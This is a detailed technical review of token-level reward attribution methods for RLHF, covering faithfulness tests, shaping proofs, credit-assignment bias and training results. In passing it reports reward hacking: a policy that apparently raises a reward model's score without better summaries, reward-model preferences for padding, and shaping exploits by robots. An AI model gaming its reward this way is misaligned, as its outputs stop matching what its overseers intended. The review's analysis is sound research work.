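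The evaluation used three reward models, with 300 new pairs of responses and three explanations for each pair. The table gives the results for FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. The last column shows how often a judge, using only the explanation, picked the response with the higher score.

| Source of the explanations | ADD | REMOVE | Both | Identifies the higher-scoring response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations (Jiang and colleagues) | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% | 74.5% |
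| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 74.6% |
| RewardExplainer before training on test results | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% | 73.6% |
| RewardExplainer after training on test results | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% | 91.6% |

The explainer in the last two rows is Qwen3-4B. On the other two reward models, 41.4% and 45.3% of the best versions' explanations passed both tests. Three training runs for one of these models averaged 43.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. The figures for contrastive explanations may be low partly because GPT-4o chose three broad attributes for each pair from a fixed list, while the other methods could describe specific behaviours.

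The gap between the last two columns is the most useful result for judging attributions. More than 90% of the trained explainer's descriptions pointed to the higher-scoring response, but fewer than half passed both tests. An explanation can correctly describe how two responses differ, and predict which one the reward model scores higher, without naming anything the reward model responds to.

The pass rates have no clear baseline. If edits moved the score up or down at random, about half of explanations would pass each test and about a quarter would pass both. The lower rates in the table are probably due to some explanations failing before any rewriting. For example, the procedure rejects behaviours that appear in both responses. He and colleagues also made random edits, but used them only to assess the quality of the rewriting.

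A further problem is that one test starts from a low score and the other from a high score. Many edits unrelated to the explanation could raise a very low score and lower a very high one, and these edits would pass both tests. Testing in both directions does guard against a rewriter that improves every text, which would fail the REMOVE test.

He and colleagues compare each rewrite with the original, without the second rewrite that Reber and colleagues use. One of their examples shows how this can mix two effects. The prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the explanation is that the better response answers directly before giving context. The lower-scoring response contradicts itself about whether cattle have wings. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start raises its score from 0.30 to 3.03, but it also supplies a clear and correct answer, so the rise may have little to do with directness.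 In the other response, the rewriter moves the correct answer to the end, and the score falls from 7.06 to 5.75. This change tests directness more cleanly, and its effect is about half as large.

The tests also count any change in the right direction as a success, however small. In another example, inviting the user to say which kind of wave they mean raises one score by 2.47 points, while removing a similar invitation lowers the other by 0.31, and both count. The explanations don't predict the size of a change, so these tests can't measure whether predicted and actual sizes agree, as a test of per-token attributions must.

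To check the rewriting, two language models rated edits to 50 pairs of responses. The average ratings were between 9.2 and 9.6 out of 10. One judge, GPT-5-mini, had also written the edits.

He et al. used explanations that passed both tests to find unwanted preferences, such as for padding or more prestigious language. They created training pairs in which the worse response had the unwanted feature and fine-tuned the reward models on them. FsfairX's accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 77.8%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8%, so the explanations account for at most part of the improvement. The other two models improved by 8.5 and 1.0 percentage points, compared with 6.0 and 0.6 from ordinary data.

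### reward-lens and attributions to internal parts

Nadaf's *reward-lens* assigns a share of the reward to each of a network's internal parts and compares these shares with the effects of intervening on the same parts. It covers 64 parts of each reward model, an attention part and a feed-forward part (MLP) in each of the 32 layers.

The comparison uses activation patching, which runs the reward model on the preferred response but replaces one part's output with that part's output from a run on the rejected response. The patching effect is the resulting change in the score. If the attributions predicted these effects well, the parts with large shares would also have large patching effects, and the rank correlation between shares and effects would be close to 1.

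| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | −0.282 | 0.125 | 0.075 | −0.027 |

No correlation was strongly positive, and the three strongest were negative. In the Skywork model's helpfulness example, the MLPs in the last three layers had the largest attributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points. The largest patching effects came from the first two layers, where swapping the MLPs changed the score by 30.31 and 11.53 points.

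Each correlation comes from a single pair of responses, so the comparison uses only six examples. Nadaf acknowledges this and calls the individual figures point estimates. Patching all 64 parts for one pair took about 30 minutes, while attribution took about 10 seconds.

The patching results are also an imperfect standard. A 30-point change in score from a swap is nearly five times the average gap of 6.4 points between preferred and rejected responses in the helpfulness set. Combining one response's early activations with the rest of another response probably put the network into a state that neither response would produce. If so, the comparison fails the validity condition, and a poor match with the attribution is hard to interpret.

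Nadaf explains the disagreement by redundancy: when one late part changes, parallel parts compensate, while later layers can't repair damage to the early ones. This doesn't fully explain the result for the last MLP, because no later layer exists to compensate for it. Another possibility is that the last MLP adds about the same amount to both responses. Patching would then have almost no effect, even if that amount is large. In that case the attribution and the patching result could both be correct, because patching measures the difference between the two responses and attribution measures the contribution to each.

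In a separate experiment in the same paper, Nadaf identified directions in the Skywork model's hidden states for six concepts, such as agreement and verbosity, and measured how closely each direction aligned with the score weights w. He then added the directions to the hidden states and recorded how much the reward changed. The two measurements matched closely, with the change in reward between 2.8 and 3.0 times the alignment for all six concepts. Such a steady ratio suggests that he added the directions near the end of the network, where the score is nearly a linear function of the hidden state, so the measurements would have matched almost automatically.

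These results concern parts of a network, and a token's attribution could be accurate where a layer's is not.

### What the papers on per-token methods report

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* describes P2T's token rewards as having "high fidelity". Its main experiments measure the accuracy of policies trained on the rewards, which is at best indirect evidence about the reward model. They don't test faithfulness or compare the gradient estimates with the actual effect of replacing tokens.

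The paper also chooses the reference input by training results. Policies did worst when P2T used an end-of-response marker as the reference, and the paper suggests that this marker affects the process reward model's scores in a way that padding does not. A few hundred direct replacements would show whether that is true.

In other method papers, Cao and colleagues print example token shares for a film review, and Koo and colleagues print them for sample text. These examples test only plausibility, because readers can judge only whether the shares look sensible. There appears to be no published faithfulness test for Attention Based Credit, SCAR, RED, Grad2Reward or the mixtures of Koo and colleagues, although a small check in an appendix would be easy to miss.

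A basic test would take little compute compared with training a policy. For 100 responses of 300 tokens each, replacing every token in turn takes 30,100 forward passes. The results would show how closely P2T's gradient estimates match the quantity they approximate, but not whether that quantity reflects what the reward model rewards in normal text.

A researcher could test faithfulness by removing or rewriting whole sentences and comparing the actual changes in reward with the sums of the token shares. The test should also include a baseline that splits the reward evenly across tokens, so that a sentence's share depends only on its length. If the reward model favours long responses, this baseline may be fairly accurate, and an attribution would need to predict the changes more accurately to show that it reflects anything more than length.

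## Does an unchanged best policy show that the attribution is right?

Chan and colleagues, Koo and colleagues, and Cao and colleagues each prove that a policy that is best under their per-token rewards is also best under the reward model's original score. Koo and colleagues conclude that this property lets their method "stay faithful to the original reward model".

An unchanged best policy means that the goal of training stays the same. It doesn't show that the right tokens received the credit, because splitting the credit at random also leaves the best policy unchanged. It also doesn't ensure that training moves toward that policy.

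### Potential-based shaping

Researchers often use reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide a learning agent toward a distant goal. The agent may then pursue the extra rewards instead of the goal. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) cites a robot that earned points for touching a football and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. Another robot earned points for cycling toward a goal and rode in small circles.

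Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that avoids the problem. A developer chooses any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, a robot that cycles in a circle loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out.

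For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. If we add up the extra rewards from one token to the end of the response, the potentials in between cancel and leave

Φ(finished response) − Φ(text before the token)

Suppose Φ is 0 for every finished response. From any point in the response onward, the extra rewards then add up to −Φ(text so far), whichever token the policy writes next. They change the value of every possible next token by the same amount, so the best next token is still the same.

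The proof requires Φ to depend only on the text so far and the final potential to be the same for every response. Forbes and colleagues explain that in tasks that end after a limited number of steps, a varying final potential can change the best policy, because the agent can influence where it finishes. They credit Grzes (2017) with the solution of setting the final potential to zero.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that any other change to the reward, except rescaling it, may make a worse policy look best unless we know something more about the task. In RLHF we usually do know something more: rewards count in full however late they arrive.

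### The proofs for attention and SHAP

Chan and colleagues first state their method without mixing, so that each token's attention share α_i r is added to the sparse reward. Their proof has three steps:

1. By the 1999 theorem, it is enough to find a potential that rises by α_i r when the policy writes token i.
2. Let the potential of a partial response be r times the total attention weight on its tokens so far.
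3. Adding token i raises that total by α_i, so the potential rises by α_i r, as required.

The second step is the problem, because both r and the attention weights depend on the finished response. In the earlier example, "Canberra, I think" scored 2.0 and "Canberra" had half the attention, so the potential after that word is 1.0. If the policy had continued with "of course" instead, the response might have scored 3.0 and "Canberra" might have had 70% of the attention, making the potential 2.1. But the theorem requires the potential after "Canberra" to be the same whatever follows it.

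Chan and colleagues define r as the score of the response the policy would go on to write. If the policy always picks its most probable token, the text so far determines that response. But the theorem has to cover every possible next token, and a token other than the most probable one changes the rest of the response and its score. The potential then changes by something other than α_i r. For a policy that samples its tokens, they suggest taking expectations, but the reward given in training still depends on the response the policy actually wrote.

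The final potential is also wrong, because it equals r, which differs between responses. The extra rewards therefore add another r to the total and double it. Doubling the score leaves the best policy unchanged if the score is the only reward. With a drift penalty, doubling the score has the same effect as halving the penalty's strength. The mixed version that Chan and colleagues use in practice avoids the doubling, because its total is always r.

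Koo and colleagues build their potential in the same way, as a running total of SHAP or LIME attributions computed on the complete response. They present the result as a property of additive attribution methods, whose token scores add up approximately to the reward. But the proof doesn't depend on additivity, because any list of numbers can be recovered from the differences between its consecutive running totals.

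This argument fails because responses can end with different running totals of the added reward. Suppose a developer adds 100 points for every exclamation mark. The running total depends only on the text so far, and it rises by exactly the extra reward at each token. By this argument, the best policy shouldn't change, but it would fill its responses with exclamation marks.

### Equal totals are enough

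The conclusion that Chan, Koo and their colleagues want is still correct, and it does not require a potential. When there is no discounting, training aims to maximise the expected sum of the rewards in a response. If the shares of every response add up to its score, every policy has the same expected sum as under the sparse reward, so the whole ranking of policies stays the same. The drift penalty does not change this, because it is the same in both cases.

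Cao and colleagues' proof for SCAR works this way, although it opens by citing potential-based shaping. SCAR adds α times each Shapley share to the sparse reward and, at the last token, subtracts α times the score. The shares add up to the score, so these changes cancel over the whole response.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduces a method for tasks with delayed rewards. It calls two decision processes return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected total reward in both. If the expected totals also match for every episode, the processes are strictly return-equivalent. The paper's first theorem is that moving rewards around within an episode leaves the best policies unchanged.

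This covers Attention Based Credit at every setting of β, including β = 1, where Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't apply. It also covers Koo and colleagues' mixtures, because the softmax makes the shares add up to the score. RED's total differs from the score only by a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies for that prompt.

Integrated gradients would need more care as a training reward. The attributions add up to the response's score minus the score of a reference input, which might be a row of padding tokens as long as the response. If the reward model scores long rows of padding differently from short ones, the policy could raise its total reward by changing the length of its response.

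### A random split has the same guarantee

Suppose a program ignores the text, gives each token a random positive weight and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Multiplying each weight by the score gives token rewards that add up to the score, so the best policy is unchanged. A rule that gives the whole score to the shortest word would also leave it unchanged. Li and colleagues similarly write in an appendix on DPO that "any type of redistributed reward" could replace RED's token rewards if it had an equivalent total.

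The proofs therefore aren't evidence that the attributions are faithful, because none of them compares the scores of two texts. They would still hold if the attribution method labeled a harmful phrase as helpful.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the full set of changes to a reward that preserve the best policies. Since many different rewards share a best policy, knowing that policy isn't enough to recover the reward that produced it, or each token's share of that reward.

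### A correct total with nothing learned

Return equivalence compares total rewards over whole responses, but PPO reinforces each token according to its reward-to-go, which excludes rewards assigned to earlier tokens. None of the method papers examines how this affects shares computed from the finished response, but a very small example shows the problem.

Suppose every response consists of two tokens, each either A or B. The reward model gives 1 point if the second token is B and 0 otherwise. The policy writes B as the second token 30% of the time, whichever token it wrote first. An attribution method wrongly assigns the whole score to the first token.

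| Response ends in | Total reward | Reward-to-go at the first token | Reward-to-go at the second token |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals are correct, so the best policy is still to write B second every time. But the second token's reward-to-go is 0 whether it is A or B, so training doesn't favor either. The first token receives points in 30% of responses, but equally often whether it is A or B, so this doesn't favor either choice on average, and the policy never improves.

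The value model can't fix this because it learns to predict the remaining reward, and 0 is the correct prediction once the first token has received the reward.

### Why dropping past rewards can bias training

The standard formula for the policy gradient shows when this happens. Let s_t be the text before token t, a_t the token itself and G the sum of all the rewards in the response. The direction that raises the expected total fastest is

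E[Σ_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t) × G]

where E is the average over the policy's responses. The total splits into P_t, the rewards paid before token t, and G_t, the reward-to-go:

G = P_t + G_t

Training normally drops P_t. To see why this is usually harmless, suppose that the text before token t already determines P_t. It then multiplies every possible next token's term by the same number, and those terms average to zero:

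Σ_a π(a | s_t) ∇log π(a | s_t) = Σ_a ∇π(a | s_t) = ∇1 = 0

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1. Dropping P_t in this case removes noise and leaves the average update unchanged.

The argument breaks down if an earlier token's share depends on token t or on anything after it. P_t then varies with the choice of token, and its terms no longer have to cancel. Training on the reward-to-go follows

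true gradient − E[Σ_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t) × P_t]

A token gets no credit for raising the shares of the tokens before it, and no blame for lowering them. In the two-token example, choosing B raises the first token's share by a full point, which cancels the point that B should have earned.

### A reasonable attribution can push the wrong way

The two-token example depends on an attribution that is plainly wrong, but Shapley values can cause the same problem. In the earlier film answer, the reward model scores "not" at 0, "good" at 2 and "not good" at −2. Suppose it also scores "bad" at −2 and "not bad" at 1. After writing "not", the policy should prefer "bad" to "good", because "not bad" scores 3 points higher than "not good".

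In "not good", the Shapley values are −2 for "not" and 0 for "good". In "not bad", they are 1.5 for "not" and −0.5 for "bad". These values make sense for each finished answer, since "bad" lowers the reward on its own and "not" reverses that effect. But the policy has already written "not" when it chooses the next word, so the reward-to-go at that point includes only the next word's share.

| Payment | Reward-to-go for "good" | Reward-to-go for "bad" | Advantage of "bad" over "good" |
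|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Prefix changes | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Even split | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley values, α = 0.8 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Shapley values, α = 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With only Shapley rewards, training makes "good" more likely after "not", although "not good" is the worse answer. Keeping 20% of the sparse reward, as Cao and colleagues do in two of their three tasks, corrects the direction, but the difference is only 0.2 points. The sign changes when α, the weight on the Shapley rewards, is about 0.86.

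The size of this effect in real training is unknown. With Shapley values, the effect disappears if each word adds a fixed amount to the score, because an earlier word's share then doesn't depend on what follows. The effect should therefore be largest where words interact strongly, as negations do with the words they negate.

Attention Based Credit can have this problem even when words don't interact. Its reward-to-go is the final score times the fraction of attention on the current and later tokens. If one continuation leads to a score of 3 with 30% of the attention on those tokens, and another leads to a score of 2 with 60%, the better continuation has the lower reward-to-go (0.9 versus 1.2).

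An even split has a milder version of the fault. If all responses have the same length, it only shrinks the differences between tokens, more so toward the end. If lengths vary, it can favour longer responses when scores are positive and shorter ones when scores are negative. For example, with a score of 2, the reward-to-go at token 51 is 1.0 if the response ends at token 100 and 1.5 if it ends at token 200. A random split behaves like an even split on average, with extra noise.

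Training could avoid the bias by giving each token the total reward instead of the reward-to-go. But every token would then receive the same amount as under the sparse reward, so the split would have no effect.

### What earlier work says about rewards that depend on the future

There appears to be no published derivation of this bias for token attributions, but work on reward shaping comes close. Forbes and colleagues extend the 1999 theorem to potentials that can depend on almost anything, provided they meet a condition. In the undiscounted case, the condition is that the expected value of the final potential minus the current one must not depend on the agent's next action.

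They also give a recipe for making an arbitrary extra reward safe. The agent receives the extra rewards, and the algorithm subtracts their total at the last step. SCAR's reward has this form, since it adds α times the Shapley shares and subtracts their total at the last token. But the proof that the recipe is safe assumes that each extra reward is "future-agnostic", meaning it doesn't depend on later actions. A Shapley share of a finished response generally depends on them, so the proof doesn't extend to SCAR. Attention shares and integrated gradients fail the assumption too.

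Forbes and colleagues also report a result by Behboudian and colleagues (2022) about an earlier shaping method whose potentials depend on the agent's actions. The method preserved the best first action in an episode but could make later choices worse. The two-token example has the same pattern, because only the first token's reward-to-go is the correct total.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina et al.) makes a stronger claim, that "even non-optimal reward redistributions ensure correct learning", because the best policies don't change. The two-token example contradicts this for any algorithm that learns from the reward-to-go and allows shares to depend on later tokens. The paper does warn that integrated gradients and a related attribution method use information from later in the sequence. It treats this mainly as a source of variance, and therefore prefers to use the differences between successive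 predictions of the final score as rewards. But more data can average out variance without removing bias. The paper also concedes that it is hard to prove that its learning method reaches the best policy.

### Why prefix changes avoid the bias

RED's shares are changes in the prefix score, so those paid before token t add up to

r(text before token t) − r(prompt alone)

The text before token t determines both numbers, so dropping these rewards can't bias the update. The table shows this for the film answer, where RED keeps the full 3-point difference between "good" and "bad".

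RED also meets the definition of potential-based shaping. The potential is the prefix score for an unfinished response and 0 for a finished one. Adding the resulting shaping rewards to the sparse reward gives exactly RED's rewards when β_c is 1. Each token before the last receives the change in the prefix score, and the last receives the full response's score minus the previous prefix score.

Li and colleagues go further than the best policy and prove that shaping leaves the advantage unchanged. Write V for the expected future reward from a given text under the original rewards, and R for the reward paid at one token. Shaping lowers the value of each text s by Φ(s), so with no discounting the new advantage is

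R + Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + [V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = R + V(s′) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the original advantage. Li and colleagues add that this allows faster convergence, which the equation alone doesn't show. If the value model were exact, RED and the sparse reward would produce the same average update. Any gain in speed must come from RED's effect on value models that are still inaccurate, or on the noise in limited samples.

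Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves a related result for several algorithms that learn the value of each action. A learner that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no shaping but starts from value estimates based on the potential. On this view, the potential acts as a first guess about which texts are promising, which can speed up learning if the guess is good and slow it down if the guess is bad.

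The lack of bias is also no evidence that RED's shares are faithful, because the same argument holds for any function of the text so far, including the output of an untrained network. Using such a network would make the rewards noisy, and a developer would learn nothing about the reward model from it, but the average direction of training would stay the same.

### The best split for training depends on the policy

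Arjona-Medina and colleagues define a redistribution as optimal when the expected future reward is zero after every action. All the news about the final score then arrives with the action that caused it, and the learner only has to average immediate rewards. They prove that, for a given policy, this requires each expected reward to equal the change in the expected final score:

expected reward = q(after this action) − q(after the previous action)

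where q is the expected final score if the policy carries on from there.

In the two-token example, the expected score after the first token is 0.3, because the policy writes B second 30% of the time. The optimal redistribution assigns 0.3 to the first token. It assigns the second token 0.7 if it is B and −0.3 if it is A, which makes the totals 1 and 0 and now gives B the correct advantage.

If the policy improves until it writes B 90% of the time, the optimal attribution for B falls to 0.1 and the first token's rises to 0.9. The reward model hasn't changed, and it still gives the whole point for B. A developer who read these attributions as an explanation of the reward model would conclude that the first token had become nine times as important as the second. The attributions measure how much each token changed the policy's expected reward, which is the right quantity for training the policy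 but doesn't describe what the reward model rewards.

RED would give the optimal redistribution if each prefix's score equalled the expected final score. Nikulkov's half-response tests suggest that standard reward models don't reliably meet that condition.

### Credit paid late, and credit added on top

A token's share of the reward reinforces that token and every token before it. In "Canberra, I think", Attention Based Credit gives the four tokens shares of 1.0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, but their rewards-to-go are 2.0, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4. The comma has the smallest share but the second-largest reward-to-go.

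How much a wrong attribution harms training therefore depends on where it puts the score. If the reward model was responding to the facts, an attribution that puts the whole score on the closing full stop is a poor explanation. As a training reward, though, it is almost the same as the sparse reward, because every token before the full stop still gets credit for the full score. Putting the whole score on the opening word harms training much more, because no later token gets any credit or blame.

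None of these guarantees apply to P2T, because it doesn't divide a fixed total. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* keeps the outcome reward, which is 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, and adds each token's process reward to its GRPO advantage. Suppose two of eight responses to a problem are correct. Each wrong response then has an outcome advantage of about −0.58. If a step in a wrong response has a process reward of 0.8, every token in that step has a combined advantage of at least 0.22, so training makes the step more likely even though the answer was wrong.

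This may be what the developer wants, since a wrong answer can contain good steps. But the process reward model can then change which policy is best. If all eight answers are correct, their outcome advantages are zero, and the process rewards alone determine the update. The paper recommends giving the added term less weight, or increasing its weight gradually, when the process reward model is less reliable.

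P2T's attributions could be faithful even if using them as rewards changed the best policy. If its gradient estimates exactly matched the effect of every token, adding the resulting rewards to the outcome reward could still favour a different policy.

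## Do attributed rewards train better policies than an even split?

The proofs about the best policy don't establish whether attributed shares help a policy learn, which only training runs can show. Chan and colleagues and Cao and colleagues each compared attributed shares with an even split on three tasks, and attributed shares scored higher in all six comparisons. But the leads range from 0.11 to 2.67 points, one of them could easily be chance, and the two papers' results conflict on whether an even split does better or worse than the sparse reward.

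### What each comparison isolates

Attributed rewards differ from the sparse reward in that they arrive throughout the response, they are unequal, and the larger ones go to particular tokens. If a policy trained on attributed rewards beats one trained on the sparse reward, any of these differences could be the cause, so researchers need controls that change one at a time.

| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
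|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward and even split | Every token receives some reward | The total |
| Even split and shuffled shares | The shares become unequal | The total, and a reward at every token |
| Shuffled and attributed shares | The larger shares go to the tokens the attribution picks out | The total and the sizes of the shares |

To shuffle the shares, a researcher runs the attribution method and then randomly reassigns the shares among the tokens of the same response. In the earlier example, attention gave the four tokens of "Canberra, I think" shares of 1.0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. One shuffle would give them 0.4, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.2, so the comma would get the share that had gone to "Canberra". If training went just as well with shuffled shares, it wouldn't matter which token got which share.

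None of the four papers discussed here reports a run with shuffled shares, so their comparisons with an even split do not separate the effect of unequal shares from the effect of putting those shares on the right tokens.

### Attention shares

Chan and colleagues trained policies with PPO on three tasks, using the same PPO settings for every way of distributing the reward across tokens. In the first task, GPT-2 wrote film reviews, and the reward was a sentiment classifier's log-odds that the review was positive. In the second, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J summarised Reddit posts, and a reward model trained on human comparisons scored the summaries. The third task was dialogue, with a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA policy and a 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data.

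The table gives the average reward over the course of training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Sparse reward | Even split | Attention shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

Attention had a clear advantage on the reviews. The even split did worse than the sparse reward, so giving the reward earlier can't explain the gain. The scale exaggerates the lead's importance, though. A score of 6.60 means the classifier gives the review a 99.86% probability of being positive, and a score of 8.32 means 99.98%. With attention, the policy learned faster, but a reader would probably not notice the difference between two such reviews.

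On summaries, the even split matched the sparse reward, and attention's lead of 0.15 is within the uncertainty. On dialogue, the even split achieved 0.66 of the 0.77-point gain over the sparse reward, or about 86%. The remaining 0.11 points may be real, since the intervals don't quite overlap. But under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that scores 0.11 higher has only a 53% chance of winning a comparison.

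The paper's best-known result comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges which of two responses is better. The judge preferred the attention-trained policy to the policy trained on the sparse reward 69.3% of the time. Chan and colleagues didn't run the same comparison against the even split, which might have beaten the sparse reward by a similar margin.

Another useful control on the film reviews used the policy's own attention, which gives unequal shares that don't come from the reward model. Two versions of this control earned slightly more than the even split and about as much as the sparse reward, with a lot of overlap between runs. Attention from the reward model did clearly better than both versions.

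An experiment on length is more favorable to the even split. Chan and colleagues restricted the reviews to four length ranges, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. As the reviews got longer, more of the sparse-reward runs failed, although the successful ones did about as well as before. Every method that gave rewards before the end of a review remained stable, including the even split. The researchers didn't search extensively for better settings, which might have prevented some of the failures.

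Chan and colleagues suggest that dense rewards help because the value model becomes more accurate, and they point to its much lower training loss. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* reports a similar drop with SHAP and LIME. But some of this drop occurs because spreading the reward across tokens leaves the value model with smaller values to predict. Suppose a 100-token response scores 10. At token 91, the remaining reward is 10 if the whole reward comes at the end, but only 1 under an even split. A 20% error gives a squared error of 4 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. A lower loss therefore doesn't show by itself that the value model predicts the response's outcome better.

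### Shapley shares

Cao and colleagues used Chan and colleagues' code for film reviews and dialogue, including the same 3-billion-parameter reward model for dialogue. They had difficulty reproducing the summarisation results, so they switched to Huang and colleagues' published code for that task. For summarisation, the policy and the reward model each had about 1 billion parameters, and the reward model agreed with people on about 74% of validation pairs.

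Their table gives the average reward on test prompts after training had converged, over five runs.

| Task | Sparse reward | Even split | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 ± 0.86 | 7.73 ± 0.02 | 9.27 ± 0.00 |
| Summaries | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 1.68 ± 0.02 | 4.35 ± 0.11 |
| Dialogue | 6.93 ± 0.00 | 6.17 ± 0.00 | 7.31 ± 0.01 |

The paper doesn't define the ± figures. A spread of 0.00 would be unusually small for five PPO runs, so the figures may measure something other than variation between runs.

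SCAR beat the even split by 1.54, 2.67 and 1.14 points. The 2.67-point margin was for summaries, where SCAR gained 2.75 points over the sparse reward and the even split gained only 0.08. The even split had almost no effect on summaries in either paper, but attribution produced a very large gain in one and perhaps none in the other.

SCAR's summaries improved less according to an LLM judge than according to the reward model. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a summary that scores 2.75 points higher should win about 94% of comparisons. When Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 1,000 pairs, it chose SCAR's summary over the sparse-reward one 61.2% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the score gaps vary from pair to pair, but a difference this large suggests that SCAR's policy partly learned to raise the reward model's score in ways that didn't improve the summaries by another judge's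 standards. On dialogue, the 0.38-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 59%, and GPT-4 Turbo chose SCAR's response 56.3% of the time.

Cao and colleagues also compared SCAR with attention shares. SCAR's win rates were 60.3% on summaries and 54.9% on dialogue, almost as high as against the sparse reward. If the judges' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, attention shares would beat the sparse reward only about 51% of the time on either task, far below the 69% that Chan and colleagues measured on dialogue. This comparison is indirect because it relies on win rates against a third policy, but it gives little support to Chan and colleagues' result.

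The extra reward-model queries also take compute, so the gain in reward has to be large enough to justify them. In a comparison on summaries, SCAR achieved more reward per GPU hour than the alternatives when its units were phrases, but less than attention shares when its units were tokens. Each curve came from a single run.

### Why the sparse reward and the even split change places

The two papers rank the baselines in opposite orders on two tasks. For film reviews, the sparse reward scored 0.61 points higher than the even split in Chan et al. but 0.87 points lower in Cao et al. For dialogue, it scored 0.66 points lower in Chan et al. and 0.76 points higher in Cao et al.

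One likely reason is that an average over training is higher for policies that improve early, while a test after convergence measures only the final policy. For example, a policy that climbs from 5 to 6.4 in the first tenth of training and stays there would average about 6.3. A policy that climbs steadily from 5 to 7 would average 6.0 but finish higher. The dialogue results would make sense if the policy trained with the even split followed the first pattern and the one trained with the sparse reward followed the second.

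For reviews, the same explanation works only if the even split learns more slowly but finishes higher. That is possible, but a single failed run could also explain the sparse reward's lower average. If four of Cao and colleagues' five sparse-reward runs had matched the even split's 7.73 and the fifth had ended at 3.4, the average would have been 6.86, as they reported. The large ± figure for the sparse reward on this task is consistent with a failed run, and Chan and colleagues saw sparse-reward runs fail in this way on longer reviews.

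Cao and colleagues also used larger batches than Chan and colleagues, with 128 reviews in each instead of 16. This doesn't obviously help explain the reversal, because a larger batch reduces noise, which should benefit the sparse reward most.

The even split may have done poorly on dialogue because it can favour longer responses when scores are positive. Cao and colleagues allowed dialogue responses of 8 to 256 tokens but restricted reviews to 16 to 24, so the policy could vary response length much more in dialogue. If so, the even split is a poor baseline for that task, and SCAR's 1.14-point lead over it exaggerates the value of attribution, since SCAR led the sparse reward by only 0.38 points.

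### Mixed attributions

Koo and colleagues tested SHAP, LIME, attention and mixtures of them found by search, but not an even split. Their first task used the same dialogue data, reward model and 7-billion-parameter starting policy as Chan and colleagues. The second used UltraFeedback, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy and a 1-billion-parameter reward model. The table shows the average reward on test prompts and the win rate against the starting policy, which GPT-4 Turbo judged with a correction for length.

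| Reward for training | Dialogue score | Dialogue wins | UltraFeedback score | UltraFeedback wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5.40 | – | 4.34 | – |
| Sparse | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.4% | 4.42 | 61.4% |
| SHAP | 5.91 | 54.0% | 4.46 | 53.8% |
| LIME | 5.86 | 54.4% | 4.46 | 59.2% |
| SHAP and LIME, searched | 6.58 | 56.3% | 4.51 | 64.8% |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, searched | 5.74 | 51.0% | 4.44 | 59.6% |

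On their own, SHAP and LIME scored slightly below the sparse reward on dialogue, but the judge preferred their responses more often. Koo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these policies were fitted less closely to the reward model's quirks. The pattern didn't hold on UltraFeedback, where SHAP had a lower win rate than the sparse reward.

The best mixture scored 0.64 points above the sparse reward on dialogue. Adding attention to that mixture lowered the score by 0.84 points, to the worst result of any trained policy. The search could have given attention no weight, so the drop mainly shows how much the outcome can depend on the search. The table gives no confidence intervals, and a 0.64-point gain is hard to credit to better attribution when adding an option to the same search can lower the score by more.

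A comparison with an even split would have been especially informative here because the softmax may have produced something close to one. Suppose SHAP gives ten tokens of a 100-token response 0.6 points each and the other ninety nothing. Dividing the score in proportion would give each of the ten tokens 10% of the reward. A softmax gives each of them about 1.7% and each of the others 0.9%, so the ten tokens that hold the entire attribution get only 17% of the reward between them. Unless individual tokens had SHAP values of a point or more, the policy received mostly an even split.

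### Prefix changes and their controls

Li and colleagues trained three policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions from the Nectar dataset and to summarise Reddit posts. These are the PPO results on test prompts.

| Task and policy | Sparse reward | Attention shares | RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA | 1.455 | −0.428 | 3.475 |
| Questions, Llama 3 | 3.965 | 2.482 | 5.625 |
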